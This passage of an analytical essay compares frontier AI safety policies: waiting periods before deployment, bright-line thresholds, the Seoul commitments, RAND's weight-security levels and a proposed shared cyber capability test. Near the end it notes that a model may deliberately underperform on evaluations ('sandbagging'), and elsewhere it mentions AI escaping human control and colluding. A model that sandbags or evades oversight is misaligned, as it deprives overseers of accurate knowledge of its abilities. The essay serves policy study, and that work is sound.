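The number of days is the kind of partial limit that Schelling thought was hard to agree on. A company that finds 60 days too long can argue for 50, and nothing about 60 makes it a natural place to stop. The wait Amodei recommends for everyone differs from the one Anthropic adopted alone, which shows how easily the number changes when rivals don't have to follow it.

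Deciding which models have to wait is even harder. Amodei's proposed law covers a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", while Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (both quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Neither phrase includes a number, so a company could divide one big improvement into many small ones and argue that none was significant.

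annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a way around this. A model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last model that had completed its wait, rather than the last model the company made. Suppose "substantially" means 20% better on some agreed scale, and the company improves its model by 5% at a time. Compared with its immediate predecessor, no version would ever have to wait. Compared with the last version that waited, the fourth improvement would be about 22% better (1.05 to the power of 4), so it would trigger the rule.

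This still requires an agreed scale. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the "perplexity" of a company's base models, meaning how uncertain they are about the next piece of text before any further training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower number. Perplexity is precise, but companies would have to measure it on the same text and in the same way. It would also miss improvements made after the basic training, which Anthropic estimates are about as important as better algorithms.

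The starting date needs a definition too. A company saves many versions of a model during training and can start using one before it considers the model finished. In annawang's proposal, the company would send an auditor a hash of each version it wanted to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one number in the model's weights would produce a different hash. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the required number of days had passed, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90.

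A hash would prove that those exact weights existed by a certain date, so the company couldn't later swap in another model. To verify that nobody had used them early, the auditor would also have to see which models are running inside the company and what people are doing with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi thinks they haven't fully done so, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

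Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical of Anthropic's 14-day rule. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. This is a serious gap, because some work is plausibly both. For example, a better method for getting a model to follow instructions might make the model safer, but it would also make the model more useful to researchers.

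A rule can be easy to check and still do little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates, from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, of how much the wait would delay two milestones. These estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
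|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Using the project's latest model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both analyses rely on the same project's work, so this isn't independent confirmation. The estimates for the 60-day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delays are short because during the wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

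Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. If the relationship between waiting and delay is linear, Gould and Bostock's two results imply that each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay, so a one-year delay would take a wait of roughly six months. The relationship may not be linear, but a 14-day wait is clearly far too short to gain a year.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic says it used the time to improve security, which may be worth more than the delay. The postponement got most of the headlines even though, by Lifland's estimate, it slowed progress less than the other measures did, so a line that is easy to report isn't necessarily the one that matters.

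### Whether there is one "risk line" to find

Karnofsky has a more basic objection, partly to his own earlier work. In 2023, he helped METR develop the idea behind Anthropic's levels. Under METR's first post on the subject, a cautious company could continue if less careful rivals were rushing ahead, but only if it said openly that it was no longer operating safely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that it was "a mistake to imagine that there was a single 'risk line'" that would make this work.

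A single bright line would have to come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risks, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. Suppose that, on a danger scale from 0 to 100, a company can no longer show that its model is safe past 40, the model becomes seriously dangerous at 60, and governments are convinced only at 80. A company that stops at 40 will seem to be "crying wolf", while one that waits until 80 will already have spent a long time in the dangerous range. No single point meets both requirements. Karnofsky thinks the real gap between the first and last of these thresholds may be vast, and he expects AI companies to be in it for a long time.

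Defenders of an early line draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If the driver doesn't know where the edge is, slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 isn't enough, and the only sensible thing is to stop. In his view, Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. Even if there were six more generations of models before AI escaped human control, and each had to wait 14 days, that would add only 84 days.

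The image is persuasive about the danger but leaves out the other cars. A driver who is alone loses only time by stopping, but stopping alone may achieve little if others keep driving and everyone will fall if any one car goes over the edge. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity to catch up. Whether a unilateral stop would help depends largely on how rivals would react, and neither can prove his prediction about that.

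Karnofsky's objection is weaker against a line that governments set in advance for everyone. A company that reached it wouldn't have to persuade anybody that its model was dangerous, because the law would already require it to stop. Karnofsky argued similarly in his 2024 paper that people can agree on what to do if AI gains some ability without agreeing on whether it soon will. Governments would still have to be convinced before anyone had clear evidence, but they might agree more easily while models were still far from the line and nobody yet had to give anything up for it.

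That time may be running out. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will require slowing AI development for many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement would probably have to be international. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

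That promise is a bright line too, but it depends entirely on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong. Lines drawn earlier, such as a compute limit, avoid this problem because people can check them without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But because these limits don't measure danger directly, they will also stop some harmless models.

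## Efforts to give the terms one meaning across companies

Giving the companies' levels the same meaning everywhere is an alternative to replacing them with a single limit, or bright line. Companies could agree on words such as "critical", on thresholds for how much help with a weapon is too much, on tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, or on safeguards that stop a particular kind of attacker. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others, and most efforts since 2024 have dealt with only one or two.

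### What companies promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, commits each developer to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples. If they can't keep a model's risk below a threshold, they promise not to develop or release it.

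The Seoul commitments standardized what a framework should contain, but not the terms in it. Companies could base their thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or how people would use the model. One company's "level 3" could therefore describe an ability while another's described safeguards. Anthropic removed the same ambiguity from its own levels later that year. The commitments state that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but not who should be able to do so.

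METR noted in its first comparison, in August 2024, that only three companies had detailed policies of this kind before the summit. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The promise probably led some companies to write frameworks, but each chose its own terms.

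Governments set a more ambitious goal at Seoul, where 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen months later, the Global Call for AI Red Lines was still asking governments to choose such limits. The American laws passed since then let each company set its own limits.

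### Sorting the companies' words

METR's comparison of company policies is the closest thing to a dictionary of their terms. By December 2025, it covered 12 policies and quoted their definitions side by side under nine headings, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights. METR describes what the companies have in common but doesn't tell them what to adopt. It has also written example frameworks, which its *Published company policies* calls "illustrative only".

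The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, proposed general terms in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which sorts thresholds into two types. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without more safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

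OpenAI's High is a threshold of the first type. Meta's High is of the second type, because Meta rates the risk of a model as it plans to release it. Meta could therefore give the same model a lower rating if only a few customers could use it than if anyone could download its weights. The model's OpenAI rating would be the same in both cases.

The Forum also found that its members broadly agree on which dangers to cover. Each member's framework includes at least two of these three: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behavior. But the Forum found no standard definition of how much harm counts as catastrophic. The British government's risk register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, for example, while California's law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

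In 2025, the Forum invited others to help harmonize the frameworks, but its general terms haven't replaced the companies' own names. In 2026, Google still used "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI still used "High" and "Critical", while Anthropic introduced "CB-1" and "CB-2". The taxonomy helps researchers who already read the frameworks, but not people who see only the labels.

### Yellow lines, red lines and common tests

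None of the 12 policies METR compared comes from mainland China, but Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, has written a framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Earlier, at the Seoul summit, Concordia's chief executive called for an "urgent" effort to agree on international red lines, according to *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*.

The Shanghai framework uses red lines to mark intolerable dangers and yellow lines to give early warning of them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these lines to seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Colors are easier to understand than codes, since most people will guess that yellow is a warning and red is worse. A yellow line has much the same purpose as Google's alert threshold.

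"Red line" already has several meanings. The Beijing statement of 2024 used it for something that no AI system should do, while the Shanghai framework uses it for a threshold that researchers compare with test results. A model's abilities could put it over such a threshold even if it has never done what the Beijing statement forbids.

Other groups are working on shared evidence and tests. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common summary of the research, but it doesn't set thresholds or assign companies' models to levels. In the United States, NIST has outlined a standard for testing and evaluating AI, and the Frontier Model Forum commented on it in September 2025. A standard like this could get companies to run and report their tests the same way, but somebody would still have to decide which results are dangerous.

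### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used shared scale measures only how well a company protects its model weights from theft. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
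|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by several people | 2 |
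| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in use by customers | 8 |

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device. Experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five groups of attackers. If a method scored above 1 for a group, RAND generally put the defenses against it at that group's level. Each level also includes the requirements of all lower levels.

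This makes the scale easier to share than the companies' own levels. The definitions don't depend on what any AI model can do, so they don't have to change with every new model. Security staff in banks and governments also already know a lot about the attackers.

The scale has spread beyond RAND's report. In the December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's recommendations ranged from SL2 for weapons to SL4 for an AI that can replace any of its research teams, although Google added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. Magic, which develops coding models, also bases its security measures on RAND's recommendations but does not commit to a numbered level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

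RAND later adapted its method to the ideas behind AI models, such as better training techniques. An employee can reveal such ideas in a short conversation, so protecting them requires different measures. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore defines separate "insight security levels".

### How one number can hide different protection

RAND wrote that its levels were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No outside body certifies that a company has reached SL3, and a company that adopts SL3 as a goal can choose measures other than RAND's to meet it. The table below compares the attackers that companies promised to stop, mostly in the wording METR collected in December 2025. The last column is a rough judgment.

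| Company and label | What the security should withstand | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, for weapons and cyber thresholds | The attackers RAND lists for SL2 | SL2 |
| G42, "Security level 2" | Terrorists, organized crime and state-sponsored groups | SL3 or SL4 |
| Microsoft, High risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not insiders with access to the weights | Between SL2 and SL3 |
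| xAI | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | About SL3 |
| Meta, Critical risk | Hacking and theft, as far as protection is "commercially practicable" | None |

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, numbers its own security levels from 1 to 4, and its "Security level 2" is a much more ambitious goal than Google's SL2. G42 describes its levels 3 and 4 in nearly the same words. Google's newer "Security Level 2+" isn't on the original scale, just as carmakers' "Level 2+" isn't on the original scale for driving automation.

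A company's security may not fit any one RAND level, as with Anthropic's ASL-3. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 doesn't cover employees who can get access to the weights. Yet Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, and RAND lists such limits only at SL4, where they are built into hardware. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. On that view, the insider gap keeps Anthropic below SL3.

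Some companies may be lower on RAND's security scale than people expect. In *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, whereas RAND's example of an SL2 system keeps them only on servers. The speaker doesn't name a company, and the practice may have changed since the talk.

The definitions are also open to interpretation, because a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, but RAND doesn't give a number for "likely". If it means stopping 90% of attempts, a company has only about a 35% chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts (0.9 to the power of 10), compared with about 90% if it means stopping 99%.

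RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which some thought unnecessary or impractical.

A nonprofit task force is now writing detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), builds on a catalog of security controls from NIST. It requires, for example, that any connection between two sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed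 to the draft but may not endorse all of it.

Requirements this specific would make SL5 much easier to audit. But the draft has already changed what the label covers. RAND considered only the theft of weights, while the task force also wants to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage, so a company could meet RAND's version of SL5 and fail the task force's. The draft also lets a company decide which of its models need SL5 and have its own chief security officer approve its facilities, so it wouldn't provide an outside check by itself.

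### Why abilities are harder to standardize than security

Eleven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison cover the security of model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds, and those thresholds don't all cover the same risks. Meta covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google also covers manipulation and AI that might undermine human control. Because Meta doesn't track manipulation, the two companies can't share a threshold for it.

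Companies also compare their models with different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A company can use a fixed baseline, as Anthropic did with the year 2023, or it can ask what a new model adds to whatever is already available, as Meta does. Suppose anyone can download a rival's model that helps novices make weapons. An equally capable new model would still be over Anthropic's threshold, but it might not be over Meta's, because it would add little to what people could already get.

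With a fixed baseline, careful companies may fall behind while others release dangerous models anyway, but with a moving one, the danger can build up through what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company objects only to models that raise the risk by at least 10% over what is already available. If ten models in a row each raise it by 5%, none reaches the limit, but together they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05 to the power of 10).

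Companies can't easily agree on a test either, because the best ones may have to stay secret. Questions that show whether a model can help build a biological weapon could also teach people how to build one. Published questions can end up in training data, so a model may do well because it has seen the answers. xAI, for example, uses an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, and its policy is to release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20. Outsiders can't compare xAI's result with another company's without seeing the questions.

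Evidence about AI abilities also changes quickly, so a definition that seems sensible one year may look wrong the next. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the chance of a failure from past failures, while AI companies rely more on expert opinion about disasters that haven't happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls setting thresholds "a challenging task", partly because people still understand AI risk poorly.

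Commercial interests make agreement harder. A shared capability threshold would determine which company has to delay its next model, and each company can roughly guess whether that would be itself or a rival. Security is also expensive, and RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would slow down research. But a company gains much more from security than from admitting that its model is dangerous, because security protects its most valuable product from theft whatever its rivals do.

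### The risk of agreeing too early

Some of the companies' early definitions would have made bad standards. If every company had adopted the 2023 version of ASL-3, they would all have had to follow its autonomy trigger, which Anthropic dropped a year later. Anthropic could change its own policy in a few months, but persuading a dozen companies and several governments to change a shared one would probably have taken much longer.

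A company following a detailed standard may also neglect dangers the standard doesn't list, according to RAND, which notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels because organizations need different protections. RAND still chose fairly specific levels because companies left to themselves can reach "wildly different" conclusions about what is secure.

Companies may also end up agreeing on the weakest proposal. Suppose the strictest standards that five companies would accept are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 on a scale of strictness. If all five have to agree, the result is 2. A majority vote could produce a 6, but the two least careful companies might then leave. A company at 9 might relax its safeguards, because it would get the same label for doing less.

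The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company from falling behind the rest, but it wouldn't strengthen a norm that is too weak.

These are good reasons not to fix every threshold now. But while companies use different tests and definitions, they can't easily learn which ones work best, so years of separate experiments may not produce a better standard. They could start by agreeing on how to report results and on security up to about SL3, where experts disagree less. They could also give every definition an expiry date, so that a poor one doesn't last.

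### What one shared level would need

A shared level is probably easiest to write for cyberattacks, because a computer can simulate the target and record whether an attack succeeded. The details in this example are invented, although the first row resembles one of Meta's thresholds.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability sentence | With its safeguards off and no human help, the model can take over a company network that has up-to-date software and multifactor login. |
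| Named test | 40 different simulated networks, with one attempt at each and a fixed computing budget |
| Pass rule | 0 to 3 takeovers means "below", 4 to 13 means "not ruled out", and 14 or more means "shown" |
| Checker | An outside institute that keeps the networks secret, runs the test and publishes the result |
| Version date | 2027 edition, which expires after a year unless the institute renews it |

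A company would then announce a result such as "Network takeover, 2027 edition: not ruled out". People could tell from this label, unlike "ASL-3" in May 2025, whether the company had shown the danger or was only being careful. Both "not ruled out" and "shown" would require safeguards, so a company couldn't avoid them by pointing to uncertain results.

The numbers in the pass rule depend on an agreement to treat a 20% success rate as dangerous. A model with exactly that rate would take control of 8 of the 40 networks on average. If the attempts are independent, it would succeed three or fewer times in only about 3% of tests, so a company could be fairly confident that a model rated "below" was under the 20% line. It would succeed 14 or more times in only about 2% of tests, so a rating of "shown" would be strong evidence that a model was above the line.

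The middle range, from 10% to about 33% of the networks, is wide because there were only 40 attempts. With 400 attempts and similar error rates, it would shrink to roughly 16% to 24%, though building 400 realistic networks would be expensive.

The checker would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and enough time to bring out its full abilities. The model might still do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging" and lists as a problem that needs more research. The institute could look for signs of this, but no pass rule can correct for a model that successfully hides what it can do.

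Version dates matter because companies often rewrite their policies. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, the latest numbered 3.4. When replacing an edition, the institute could run the old and new tests on the same few models and publish both results. People could then tell whether a model's status changed because the model improved or because the definition changed.

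Safeguards should have a separate label from capabilities. A law or an agreement could require any model not rated "below" to meet RAND's SL3 for protection against theft and to undergo a separate test of its protections against misuse. If SL3 later proved too weak, lawmakers could require SL4 without changing what the capability label means.

A shared level for biological weapons would be harder to write. Companies could adopt the capability description that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly share, and agree on a checker and a date. But they don't have a good test to specify, which is why Anthropic's models ended up in the zone of ambiguity. Until researchers find a faster test that predicts real laboratory success, most leading models would probably be rated "not ruled out" under a pass rule that reflected this uncertainty.
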